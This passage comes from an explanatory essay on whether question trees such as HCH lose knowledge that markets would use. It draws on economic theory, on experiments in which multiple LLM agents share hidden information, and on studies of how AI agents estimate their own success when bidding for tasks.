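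These theorems are about traders who each want something different, but Marschak reports similar results for a firm whose managers are completely loyal. In one example, a sales manager sells two products made by two plants, and the second plant buys a material from a third. The sales manager sends each of the first two plants a price and gets back a quantity, and the second plant does the same with the third. Of the six numbers exchanged, the sales manager and the second plant each handle four, and the other two plants each handle two. If returns diminish throughout, no scheme that always finds the most profitable plan can let anyone handle fewer numbers, excluding schemes that pack several numbers into one.

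Another result in the survey bears directly on the shape of a question tree. Under similar conditions, a strict hierarchy can manage with the fewest possible numbers only if the firm's members can be arranged so that the people affected by each decision are connected without an outsider passing messages between them. This is impossible if, for example, three engineers are designing a machine and every pair has to agree on a connector. A tree joins only two of the three pairs, so the hierarchy adds work by making one engineer pass along messages about a connector that doesn't concern them.

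Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved the most general result. Any procedure that is certain to find the most valuable allocation must also reveal prices that support it. This holds even if everyone tells the truth, so it does not depend on incentives. In a survey chapter, Segal presents the result as a formal version of Hayek's insight.

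To see the idea behind the proof, suppose two helpers want the same computer for an hour, and after some discussion the centre is sure that the first should have it. The centre must have learned enough to rule out that the second helper values the hour more. It may have learned, for example, that the hour is worth at least $8 to the first helper and at most $8 to the second. At a price of $8, the first would take the computer and the second would leave it, so the centre has found a price even if it only asked questions and nobody mentioned money.

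This is the best evidence for Wentworth's side of the argument. But it also applies to question trees, so it doesn't count against them. A tree that reliably finds the best allocation has gathered the information in those prices in some other way.

### When one price per item is not enough

The prices in Nisan and Segal's theorem can be far more complicated than the price of tin. Suppose the centre has two graphics processors to hand out. One helper needs both to run a large model, for a job worth $10. Another needs only one, for a job worth $6. The first helper should get both. But to stop the second from taking one, each processor has to cost at least $6, so the pair costs at least $12, more than the first helper's job is worth. No price per processor gives the right result, so the centre needs a separate price for the pair.

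The number of possible bundles doubles with each added item. Thirty different items can form more than a billion bundles, and in the worst case the centre needs a price for every one. Accepting a less valuable allocation than the best one does not always make the communication manageable. If two helpers want the thirty items, the centre can secure at least half of the greatest possible value by giving everything to whichever helper values the whole collection more. Nisan and Segal proved that guaranteeing any more than half would require the two helpers to send at least 155 million bits in the worst case.

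How bad this is depends on how the items fit together. If they are substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one never makes anybody want less of another, thirty prices are enough. If each extra item adds less than the one before, the centre can give each item in turn to whoever gains most from it, and get at least half of the possible value using 60 reported numbers. If the items are identical, a close approximation takes very little communication. The impossibility results apply to a centre that must be ready for any pattern of needs, and most centres know something about the pattern in advance.

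Increasing returns cause a related difficulty. Suppose two helpers share ten hours of computing, and each has a job that takes six hours and is worth nothing unfinished. The first helper's job is worth $60 and the second's is worth $50. At $9 an hour, the first helper buys six hours and four go unused, so a board like Lange's would lower the price. Below $8.33, the second helper also wants six hours, which raises total demand to twelve. No price brings demand to ten, so the board would keep adjusting forever. If each helper described its job, such as "six hours, worth $60", the centre could decide at once.

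Marschak cites work showing that, with increasing returns, a perfect result can require an infinitely long list of numbers, but Nisan and Segal found that a short list is usually enough for a nearly perfect result.

### Which case do subquestions resemble?

Computing time comes closest to the material in Groves and Radner's model. The first hour on a question usually achieves more than the tenth. A helper could report how much another hour would improve its answer, and the helper above it could move time to the questions where it would help most. Simple prices would also suit searches for the same fact in different places, since those searches are substitutes.

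A lemma in a proof, by contrast, has no value of its own that a helper could report, because a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with one lemma missing is not a proof. The lemma's value depends on whether the other helpers succeed, just as one graphics processor was useless to the helper that needed two. The agents that proved the theorem used a shared list of unproved statements, which showed what was missing better than a price would have. Most reports and plans fall somewhere in between, because a report with a weak chapter is still worth something.

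The theorems are also about things that people use up. If Unit A takes a tonne of material, Unit B can't have it, but a helper that learns something about pumps can tell every other helper and still know it. A price can be useful for deciding how much effort to spend finding a fact. Once somebody has found it, charging for it would only discourage helpers from using it.

The hospital example fits the theory. The twenty wards could be a team, with one shared budget and no wish to gain at one another's expense. If the managers asked each ward what discount it would need, they would get the right split order without a market. The pharmacist's answer of $9 is like Unit A's report of 8 because it sums up everything the ward knows in the one number the centre needs.

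But the managers would have to ask for that number instead of asking whether the two fluids are equivalent. They would also have to know how the wards affect one another, as Groves and Radner's centre knows its formula. If the pharmacist's ward regularly lent its pumps to the ward next door, the switch would cause trouble there too, and both wards' figures might leave it out.

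## What knowledge a question tree loses

Hayek's argument does not apply to HCH when the task is a puzzle that fits on one page. Every helper in HCH is a copy of the same person, so each one can read the page and bring the same knowledge to it.

But the copies stop being interchangeable once they start work, because they learn different things. The same is true of copies of an AI model. One reads the manuals for a hospital's pumps, another reads its invoices, and a third works out how the parts of a program interact. A fourth checks a supplier's stock at nine o'clock, but the stock may change before the person at the top decides at noon.

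A question tree can lose what these helpers know because nobody asks for it, because the helper can't put it into words or fit it into the space allowed for the answer, or because the answer comes too late to use. Which of these is most likely depends on the kind of knowledge, as does the help a market could give.

| What helpers come to know | Likeliest loss in a tree | Would a market avoid it? |
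|---|---|---|
| Facts from documents or instruments that only some of them see | Nobody asks | Yes, if the fact by itself changes what its holder would charge or bid |
| Understanding built up during the work | It does not fit into the answer | Yes, while the same helper keeps the job |
| The present state of a changing world | The answer comes too late | Often, if the person who knows can trade at once |

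### Facts that nobody asks for

Psychologists have studied unshared facts since the 1980s with a task called a *hidden profile*. Everyone in a group knows some facts, which point to the wrong choice. Each member also knows something that the others don't, and the group can find the right choice only by pooling these facts. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, summarises 65 studies of human groups. The groups spent much more time on the facts everyone knew than on unshared ones, and solved far fewer hidden profiles than groups whose members each had all the information.

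*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a collection of 65 such tasks for AI agents. In one of them, four agents decide where to send people in a disaster. All four are told that a bridge leads to West City, that a tunnel leads to East Town, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent is also told that the river is just below the bridge, another that a dam upstream is about to release water, a third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. None of these facts looks decisive alone, but together they rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

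Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for a single agent with all the facts. The best groups, made up of copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1 per cent. With GPT-4.1, discussion raised accuracy by 34.8 points in groups of three and by 0.6 points in groups of seven, although the tasks differed between group sizes.

People found the tasks hard too, but discussion helped them more. On three of the tasks, human accuracy rose from 12.5 per cent before discussion to 38.5 per cent after it, compared with 60.4 per cent for people who had all the facts. Discussion closed just over half of the gap for people and less than a third for GPT-4.1. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) reports a similar contrast on a card puzzle. A card that only one member had picked almost always came up early in human groups' discussions,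 but often never came up in discussions between language models.

HiddenBench shows that the failure exists, but not how common it is. Li and colleagues deliberately made the shared facts misleading, and for most of the collection they kept only tasks that GPT-4.1 could solve with all the facts but not with only some of them. The agents also talked as equals, with no centre to question them.

*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a question tree. A coordinator questions one helper at a time, then makes the decision. The problems come from 12 collections of real material, including contracts, company filings, medical papers and source code. For each problem, Park and colleagues identified a minimal set of facts needed for the right decision. Across eight models, success fell by 22.9 percentage points when they divided those facts among the helpers instead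 of giving them all to one agent. It fell by another 19.9 points when the helpers had to find the facts in the original documents. The tree may not account for all of this further drop, since a single agent would also have to search the documents.

Park and colleagues traced part of the loss to narrow questions. On 59 finance problems, they compared the coordinator with a round robin, in which helpers took turns commenting on the whole problem. The round robin scored 17.8 points higher when each helper held one fact, and 31.4 points higher when one helper held all the facts but one. The helpers who mattered nearly always got to speak, but a question could cover only part of what a well-informed helper knew. When the conversations were replayed with the same speakers in the same order, but with every question replaced by "It is your turn to contribute", the coordinator's extra disadvantage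 disappeared. This is direct evidence for the critic's premise that an asker may be unable to frame the right questions.

A market would use such a fact if it changed what its holder would charge, as the pumps did for the pharmacist. The market would do worse with facts that matter only in combination. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent puts the chance of a match at 50 per cent, whichever connector it has seen. The price in a prediction market on the match would stay at 50 cents, because neither agent would have reason to trade. In a fuller version with 60 orders, pooling the agents' probabilities gave the right answer for 44 orders, while passing on the specifications gave it for all 60.

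In principle, HCH could assign a helper to consider every combination of facts. But 10,000 facts make about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples, so a real tree would still need someone to guess which facts belong together.

### Understanding that does not fit into an answer

In late 2018, Ought tested whether programmers could pass on their understanding of a problem to strangers. Ought (2018) described the project, called Relay, as exploratory and short-term. Volunteers spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming problem, then left their notes and code for someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, while one person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes.

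In the longest chain, 41 people failed to solve a problem, probably because of one faulty line of code that nobody found in a ten-minute turn. One player remembered opening a ten-page document and spending the whole turn reading it. The player made good progress whenever somebody had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, because that step didn't require understanding the rest.

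In the relay, players' notes left out much of what they had understood and took a long time to read. Badly chosen questions were not the problem, since each player could read everything the earlier ones had written. Ought did not run a controlled comparison, and it thought practised players might do better. The result is also weak evidence about current models, which can read ten pages in seconds.

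Ought then experimented with trees and found that they grew too large. According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), splitting any interesting task took an enormous amount of work, so the researchers began to split the judging of answers instead. A judge who could read only 650 characters of a music review had to decide which of two experts was describing it honestly. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question gave another judge the same kind of decision. After two months, 22 people had worked on 42 subquestions in one tree, and it was still unfinished.

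Ought (2020) then tried smaller trees, with claims about 49 film reviews. An expert who had read a review made a true or false claim about it and backed the claim with subclaims and short quotations. A second expert could reply only with other quotations. Each judge saw a single step of the argument. The judges' combined verdicts were right for 69 per cent of the claims, compared with 55 per cent when judges saw only the claim. Ought chose the rules for combining the judgments after seeing the data, and other rules gave worse results.

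Some of the mistakes happened because the necessary context would not fit into a quotation. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The review called the activists "kids" and "brats", and a reader of the whole review could tell that they were immature adults, but the hints were scattered and no 200-character extract contained enough of them. Under one of the rules, the judges accepted nine false claims. In eight of those cases, they failed to notice that a necessary piece of evidence was missing, much as the hospital managers failed to notice that nobody had mentioned pumps.

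AI agents also do worse when they have too little room to answer. When Park and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on legal problems, raising the limit on each message from 32 to 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words) increased success from 55.3 to 78.6 per cent. Doubling the limit to 256 tokens brought no further gain.

Even when a message arrives intact, the receiver may not be able to use it. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided the data for 30 computing tasks among teams of 2 to 100 agents and ran 1,620 experiments. With one of their models, success rates were 15 to 49 per cent lower for teams of two than for a single agent, and at least 80 per cent lower for teams of 50 on the harder tasks. Because many answers were close but wrong, Liu and colleagues conclude that agents often collect enough information but fail to combine it. However, an answer could also be slightly wrong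 because one number never arrived. The experiments also required every agent to finish with the complete answer, whereas in a question tree only the person at the top needs it.

A market avoids the handover because the contractor who understands a job keeps it until it is done and sells a finished program. The buyer only has to check that the program works. A tree can copy this by letting a helper stay on a subquestion for as long as necessary, though Stuhlmüller's version deliberately limits helpers to 15 minutes. Neither arrangement helps if the buyer needs to understand the program, for example to connect it to another one.

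### Answers that arrive too late

Some facts, like the shipper's news of half-empty steamers, can lose their value on the way up the tree. If a stock figure passes through ten helpers who take two minutes each, it is 20 minutes old when it reaches the top, and the supplier's last pallet of fluid bags may be gone by then. In a market, a supplier who sees stock running low can raise the price at once, without waiting to be asked. A market therefore has an advantage with short-lived facts, but the advantage shrinks as the helpers get faster.

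A helper may also report before anyone knows what will matter. One online critic compared a helper in factored cognition to a colleague who presents a report at a meeting and then leaves. If somebody later suggests an idea that the colleague tried last week without success, nobody in the room can point out that it failed. In a market, the colleague would still be around to turn down the work or bet against the idea.

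Keeping a shared record up to date is hard. In one of Han's experiments, agents received dated observations, with later ones replacing earlier ones, while software maintained a table of the current state. Across three models, a reliable table helped more than a deliberately unreliable one by 15, 15 and 30 percentage points. Only the 30-point difference was clearly more than chance.

### Problems that do not come apart

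Most of these losses occur where one helper's part meets another's, so they would matter less if every problem had clean boundaries. In 2022 Wentworth argued that many problems don't. He accepted that some divide well, as production lines show. But a safety scheme that relies on question trees has to split every hard subproblem it meets, and he thought the scheme could fail if there were just one that people couldn't split without missing a crucial consideration.

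Wentworth cited Ought's relay and everyday business experience. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows contract law. Wentworth expected an owner who also knew the law to write a much better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together.

A commenter who had worked on many engineering teams said that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but only if they constantly explain things to one another, because the best solution to a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm. If a manager sent that problem to a laser specialist as a separate subquestion, the specialist would probably suggest a better laser.

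Other readers were less convinced. One pointed out that nearly all start-ups that sell for more than $100 million have over 100 employees, which suggests that dividing work helps. Wentworth replied that success tends to cause hiring, and that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He added that a company of 100 people is a poor test of factored cognition because each employee can take on a large piece of work.

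Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed with Dai that copies of an AI would have less trouble with office politics. He added that a designer can work out one elaborate procedure and give it to every copy with no extra effort. Shah had predicted that the relay would struggle, and said that 30 minutes a turn would have made him more optimistic. Wentworth accepted the point about procedures, but thought that if so much depended on them, somebody should be testing them on people.

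Wentworth's argument is strong against a tree of short, isolated tasks but weaker against current agents, because a tree doesn't have to split a problem that one helper can handle whole. A model that can read 1,600 pages could consider the laser and the algorithm together. The argument still applies to problems too big for any one helper, though how strongly depends on the subject. Wentworth was much more optimistic about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world, and the formal proofs of 2026 support his optimism about mathematics.

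He also said that a competitive market with many interchangeable products is a good factorisation of a production problem. Miners can sell tin to a pewter maker without knowing what pewter is, and the pewter maker doesn't need to know how they mined it. The price of tin can carry so much information because buyers need to know little else about it.

Prices are unlikely to make up for dividing a question badly. An engineer who buys lasers from one firm and algorithms from another can't tell from the two prices that a different algorithm would make a cheap laser good enough. Someone who understands both lasers and algorithms has to notice that. The two firms could not easily write a contract for that discovery in advance, which is one of Coase's reasons for putting such people in the same company.

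In a question tree, the asker chooses how to split a question, while in a market anyone can offer to divide the work another way. When Wentworth imagined many copies of himself tackling a hard problem, he pictured small teams, online forums, independent contractors, and bounties with a secondary market in the people pursuing them. He doubted that his copies would tolerate a bureaucracy. But this freedom doesn't require prices. On Prove2Me, any agent could propose a new way to split a theorem without anyone having to pay for it.

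### Repairing the tree

The simplest fix is to ask helpers to share more, but this helps only a little. On three HiddenBench tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents scored 20 to 24 per cent when told to be cooperative, 36.7 per cent when told that others might have different information, and 46.7 per cent when told to share everything they had. Discussion beyond 15 rounds brought no further improvement.

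Agents did much better when Li and colleagues gave them a fixed procedure. In each of two rounds, every agent stated one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the current favourite might be wrong. Each agent then summed up the best evidence and the remaining doubts, and voted. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7 to 80.0 per cent. The score reached 92.6 per cent when software attached all of each agent's facts to its first message, so the procedure achieved about 86 per cent of the gain from full disclosure. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it achieved about 68 per cent of that gain.

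Agents can easily share everything they know when each has only a few short facts. A helper with 80 pages of ward records would have to choose what to share, though it might not have to choose perfectly. Han gave agents a puzzle with 12 possible answers and 16 clue cards, and varied how many cards they saw between them. When the group pooled 36 per cent of the decisive clues, it was right 26 per cent of the time. With 76 per cent of the clues, it was right 96 per cent of the time. A more capable model did not make up for missing clues. A small model with the complete table scored 58 points higher than a model almost nine times its size with partial views.

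Shared notes have had mixed results. Li and colleagues added a secretary to summarise each round, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 17.3 to 71.3 per cent but GPT-4.1's only from 3.7 to 24.1. Liu and colleagues found that shared files mostly worked less well than messages. The agents that proved Fermat's theorem did rely on a shared record, but Lean had checked the proofs in it, so an agent could use a result without having to judge whether it was correct.

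Follow-up questions work well when the asker knows what is missing. Chu and Shen gave one agent a table of 16 or 64 repair decisions and told another agent which entry mattered. With room for only 64 tokens, the pair answered correctly in all 100 cases if the second agent asked first, and in 74 if the first agent had to send entries without knowing which one mattered. When a more compact code let the whole table fit, asking made no difference. But nobody at the hospital knew that information about pumps was missing, so nobody could have asked a follow-up about it.

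Helpers could volunteer information nobody asked for, but this can do harm. On 44 tax problems, Park and colleagues let every helper contribute, including those who had none of the necessary facts. When they gave these uninformed helpers long source documents to read, the success rate fell from 69.7 to 22.5 per cent, although the helpers with the facts had the same material as before. Deleting the uninformed helpers' messages brought the rate back to 68.9 per cent.

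Training might teach agents when to speak. Park and colleagues trained a small model on finance problems, rewarding only the quality of the final decision. Its score on 40 new problems, each for a team of four, rose from 25.5 to 40.8 per cent. On legal problems, a coordinator trained on commercial contracts learned to question every helper and kept doing so on merger agreements, but its score on the merger agreements barely rose, from 5.1 to 5.6 per cent.

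At the hospital, asking every ward a catch-all question might have been enough. The managers would have had twenty replies to read, and one would probably have mentioned pumps. A tree with a million helpers would produce a million replies. One way to reduce that number would be to charge helpers a small fee for each remark and pay them for the useful ones, but this would work only if helpers can tell which of their remarks are worth the fee.

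## Whether AI agents know enough about themselves to bid

Agents that bid for work, like agents that pay a fee to speak, need to know what they can offer. In a *task auction*, a buyer describes a task, and agents submit bids that state their price, their chance of success, or both. The buyer gives the task to the best bidder, checks the result and pays. An agent that solved a similar problem yesterday can bid low, so the buyer benefits from that experience without having to ask about it. But an agent that misjudges its ability may win tasks it can't do or lose tasks it would have done well.

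### Announce, bid, award

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) set out the basic bidding procedure for networks of computers in which no machine had enough information to solve the whole problem. In its main example, sensors spread over a wide area track vehicle traffic. A machine with plenty of computing power but no sensors needs signal data, so it broadcasts an announcement giving the type of task, the machines that may bid (those with a sensor in area A), the details a bid must contain, and a deadline. Each sensor machine waits until just before the deadline, in case a nearer machine announces the same task, and then bids by listing its position and sensors. The announcing machine picks bidders that together cover the area and sends each an award naming the sensors to use.

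Smith's bids listed facts that a machine could read off its own hardware, not prices, so self-knowledge was not a problem. Smith was also much less hopeful than Hayek about relying on a single number. He doubted that machines could use one to decide which task to prefer, because they might disagree about what was important.

A machine that won a task could split it and announce the parts, so a contract net tends to grow into a hierarchy. It then resembles a question tree in which helpers choose their own questions. *Multi-Agent Scheduling with LLM-Assisted Contract Net Negotiation for Stream Processing* (2026) describes a contract net in which language-model agents can revise or withdraw a bid after learning more about the task.

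*A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* (Wellman, 1993) describes WALRAS, a system that uses prices to solve problems such as transport planning by running a small artificial economy. Each agent bids by submitting a curve that shows how much of a good it would buy or sell at every price. A separate auction for each good finds the price at which supply matches demand and posts it. Agents then revise their bids for other goods, and the process repeats until no bids change. Agents don't need to know that other agents exist, and each keeps its own calculations private. Wellman could guarantee that prices would settle if the goods were substitutes, the same condition under which Nisan and Segal found that one price per item is enough.

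Wellman's agents can calculate their costs exactly from formulas a programmer wrote, but a language model that offers to fix a bug has no such formula.

### When an auction beats a fixed rule

*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) starts with a simple model of what an auction could achieve. In it, a buyer can use a cheap, weak agent or an expensive, strong one, and each agent knows on seeing a task whether it can do it. The buyer pays only for success, so an agent that expects to fail doesn't bid, and the cheapest agent that can do the task wins.

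Suppose a finished task is worth $10. The cheap agent costs $1 per attempt and can do half of all tasks. The strong agent costs $3 and can do 80 per cent, both of the tasks the cheap agent can do and of those it can't. The buyer gains an average of $5 a task by always using the strong agent and $4 by always using the cheap one. Running both finishes 90 per cent of the tasks but costs $4 each time, so the average gain is again $5. In the auction, the cheap agent takes the half it can do, the strong agent takes most of the rest, and neither attempts the tenth that both would fail. The buyer still gets 90 per cent of the tasks finished, but the average cost falls to $1.70 and the gain rises to $7.30.

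This advantage disappears if the agents know only their averages. The cheap agent then needs $2 for each success to cover its failures, and the strong agent needs $3.75, so the cheap agent always bids lower. The auction gains only $4, less than the buyer would get by always using the strong agent. Fradkin and Krishnan accept that real agents will never judge a task perfectly, but argue that an auction can help if an agent's judgement adds even a little to what the buyer already knows about how well that agent suits the task.

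Fradkin and Krishnan give two replies to the objection that AI models may have no private information, since there are only a few leading models and the buyer can test them all. The first is that nobody can fully predict how a given model will do on a given task, even when its design is public. That is true, but the model may be no better than the buyer at predicting its own performance. The second reply is stronger. Besides a model, an agent has tools, instructions and files, which may belong to somebody other than the buyer. In HCH, by contrast, the only private information an auction could use would be what each copy had read so far.

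### What six models predicted

Fradkin and Krishnan tested how well six models could predict their own performance on 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Each task comes with tests that show whether a fix works. Before starting a task, each model was given the bug report and estimated its chance of fixing the bug in one attempt and how many tokens it would use.

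| Model | Stated chance | Pass rate | Tokens forecast | Tokens used | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% |
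| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% |

The models' pass rates were similar, between 75 and 81 per cent, but their stated chances of success ranged from 61 to 93 per cent. Gemini and GPT-5.2 passed exactly the same share of tasks, yet Gemini's average forecast was almost 30 percentage points higher. All six models underestimated their token use. *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, the pair's plain-language account, puts the median forecast at about a fifth of actual use, and Gemini's at about a fiftieth.

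A bidder needs more than *calibration*, the match between stated chances and results. A model that gives itself an 80 per cent chance on every task and passes 80 per cent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help a buyer decide which tasks to give it. They would help if the model gave higher chances to the tasks it will pass than to the ones it will fail, which researchers call *discrimination*. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures discrimination separately from calibration. Fradkin and Krishnan used the Brier score, which depends on both. It is the average squared gap between forecast and result, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. Four of the six models would have scored better by forecasting their own average pass rate for every task. The other two, both Claude models, did only slightly better than that rule.

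### How overconfidence wins

Fradkin and Krishnan then turned each forecast into a bid. Suppose an agent receives its bid if it succeeds, pays a penalty if it fails, and pays for its tokens either way. If p is its chance of success, it breaks even at a bid of

(token cost + penalty × (1 − p)) / p.

With a token cost of $0.10 and a $2 penalty for failure, an agent that estimates its chance of success at 80 per cent needs $0.63 to break even. One that estimates 93 per cent asks for only $0.26, and one that estimates 63 per cent asks for $1.33. If the actual chance is 80 per cent for all three, the overconfident agent will accept jobs that lose money on average, and the underconfident one will turn down jobs that would be profitable on average.

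In the simulated auctions, each model bid alone against a secret maximum price, drawn at random between $0 and $1, and won if its bid was lower. Gemini won 84.6 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 won 5.4 per cent, although they were equally able. GPT-5.2 earned about half a cent per task, but would have earned 38.5 cents if it had known which tasks it could do. The simulation doesn't show which model would win if they bid against one another, but the lowest bid would have an advantage there too.

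Next, Fradkin and Krishnan gave each model a short summary of its record on the other tasks, including its pass rate and how far off its forecasts had been. The average stated chance of success rose from 72.7 to 80.6 per cent, close to the actual pass rate of 79.0 per cent. More work went to the OpenAI models and less to Gemini. But average profit fell from 8.5 to 8.2 cents per task, and bidding with perfect knowledge would still have earned about 23 cents more. The summary described each model's general performance, but a bid should also reflect how well the particular task suits the model.

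### Twenty-nine passes, then twenty-three

Fradkin and Krishnan also let the six models bid for 50 of the tasks in a working system. Each bid included a price and a chance of success. The operator combined these into a score, allowing for running costs and the harm from a failure, and gave the task to the highest scorer. If the first attempt failed, a different model could try.

| Who did the work | Tasks passed out of 50 |
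|---|---|
| Six models, chosen by auction | 29 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 24 |
| Six models, chosen by a central router | 27 |
| Six models, chosen by auction (rerun) | 23 |
| Six models, chosen by auction after seeing their own records | 28 |

The auction's apparent lead in the first two rows may reflect its access to six models, since GPT-5.2 had only itself. A fairer comparison is the central router, where GPT-5.2-pro read the tasks and a list of available models, then assigned the work directly. The router beat the auction's rerun by four tasks, mainly because Gemini again bid aggressively and won work that other models would have done better.

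None of these differences is reliable, so the test offers no good evidence that bidding helped. The same auction passed 29 tasks in one run and 23 in another, so chance alone can produce a gap as big as any between the methods. Better tools mattered more than the method of choosing a model. GPT-5.2 alone passed 37 of the 50 tasks when it used a system that let it run tests and revise its work. The models tested date from late 2025, and newer ones may estimate their own abilities more accurately.

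### Harder tasks and other mistakes

Each model's bias changes with the difficulty of the tasks, so a buyer can't reliably correct the bids by adding a few points for GPT-5.2 and subtracting some for Gemini. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models of the same generation to estimate their chances of success on 100 harder software tasks. Before starting, Gemini 3 Pro gave itself a 99 per cent chance on average, but it succeeded 22 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2-Codex was also overconfident, although the closely related GPT-5.2 had underestimated its chances on MarketBench. After reviewing finished work, GPT-5.2-Codex put the chance of success at 73 per cent, when the true rate was 35 per cent. Raising its forecasts based on the results from the easier tasks would have increased the error.

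The models were also poor at telling their successes from their failures. When a task that a model solved was paired with one that it failed, the model's forecast before starting work was higher for the solved task 62 per cent of the time for GPT-5.2-Codex, 64 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53 per cent for Gemini. Guessing would pick the solved task 50 per cent of the time. These figures are rough because there were only 100 tasks, and the true figure for GPT-5.2-Codex could plausibly be as low as 50 per cent. Telling a reviewing model to look for bugs made it less overconfident. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered the forecasts for good and bad work by about the same amount, so they were no better at separating the two.

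Some apparent self-knowledge may just be knowledge of which tasks are hard, which a central router can acquire too. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested small agents on household chores in a simulated home. Without special training, the smaller agent's confidence correctly ranked easy chores above hard ones in 88 per cent of comparisons. It was right in 65 per cent of comparisons between attempts at the same chore, while a rule that considered only how many steps the agent had taken was right in 75 per cent. Bidders in an auction all face the same task, so they need a skill closer to comparing attempts at the same chore.

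Even a bidder that knows its chances of winning can choose a bad bid. Suppose an item is worth $10 to an agent, and a bid of $4, $6 or $8 would win 40, 70 or 90 per cent of the time. The best bid is $6, which gives an average profit of 0.7 × $4, or $2.80. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026), small reasoning models were given the odds and faced choices like this. In one setting, based on eBay prices, their mistakes cost them 7 to 17 per cent of the profit they would have made by always choosing the best bid. For several models, more than half of the loss came from choosing the highest bid on the list.

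### Honest bids can still be wrong

Economists have good ways to get bidders to report honestly. In *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026) use an auction in which each provider reports its chance of success and its cost. Its score is the average value of its answer minus that cost. If a good answer is worth $10, a provider with a 90 per cent chance and a cost of $2 scores $7, and a rival with a 70 per cent chance and a cost of $1 scores $6. The provider with the higher score does the work and receives $10 if the buyer accepts the answer and nothing if not. Either way, it pays the buyer the rival's score of $6. After covering its own $2 cost, it makes $1 on average.

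If the rival claims a 90 per cent chance, its score rises to $8 and it wins. It then pays $7 and spends $1 on the work for an expected return of $7, so it loses $1 on average by exaggerating. Chen, Xin and colleagues report a better balance of cost and quality than central routers achieved. But a rival that sincerely believes it has a 90 per cent chance will make the same bid and take the work from the better provider. Repeated losses might correct that belief, if the agent can learn from them.

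Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, built such learning into their agents. They gave each agent a small separate network that learned from its profits and losses, rather than asking a language model what to bid. In one test, eight agents searched four separate document collections, and another agent wrote answers from what they found. After training, this market answered 73.4 per cent of questions correctly. A single central agent answered 48.4 per cent correctly when it ran on the same model, and 78.8 per cent when it ran on a stronger model at about ten times the market's cost.

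The comparison favours the market a little, because the bidders were trained and the central agent was only prompted. The market's result also depended on the training method, and with another method it reached only 40 per cent. On questions that required facts from two documents, the market only tied with the central agent. More importantly for Hayek's argument, a central model, rather than the bidders themselves, rated each agent's relevance to each question from 0 to 10, and the networks based their bids on those ratings. Gemp and colleagues list this central assessor among the limitations of their system.

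### Bidding with a plan

An agent can also show the buyer how it would do the job. In Alazraki, Shen and colleagues' *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), four agents of different sizes each submit a short plan. A central formula estimates the cost of the job from the plan's length and the agent's price per token, and the plan's value mainly from ratings by a jury of all four agents. If an expensive agent is ahead, cheaper ones can study winning and losing plans from past auctions and try again.

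This division of labour makes sense because small agents are nearly as good as large ones at easy work but much worse at hard work. The smallest agent did about 90 per cent as well as the largest on tasks that take a person a few seconds, but only about 21 per cent as well on the longest tasks, which take a person up to an hour. The auctions cut use of the largest agent by 52 per cent and total cost by 35 per cent. Using the largest agent for everything gave a success rate of 63.8 per cent on search tasks and 58.4 per cent on coding, and the auctions raised these to 67.3 and 61.1 per cent.

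The auctions had a higher overall success rate than the largest agent, even when agents could not revise their plans. None of the four conventional routers in the study did, so the plans must have contained useful information that the routers lacked. Fradkin and Krishnan don't count this method as a true market, because no agent sets a price based on its own chance of success. It may work because the jury judges what the agents propose to do, so they don't have to know how likely they are to succeed. A question tree could use the same method by asking several helpers how they would split a question before choosing one of them.

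### Paying to find out

Agents with their own documents are the most likely to have private knowledge. A medical specialist agent, for example, can search its library for relevant material before bidding. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) examines when such a check is worth its cost. Suppose a buyer already has an offer worth 60 cents, and a specialist's help is equally likely to be worth 40 or 90 cents. Without checking, the buyer would choose the specialist and get 65 cents on average. If the specialist checked first, the buyer would get 90 cents half the time and take the 60-cent offer otherwise, for an average of 75 cents, so the check is worth up to 10 cents. If the existing offer were worth 95 cents, the check would be worth nothing because the buyer would keep that offer whatever the result.

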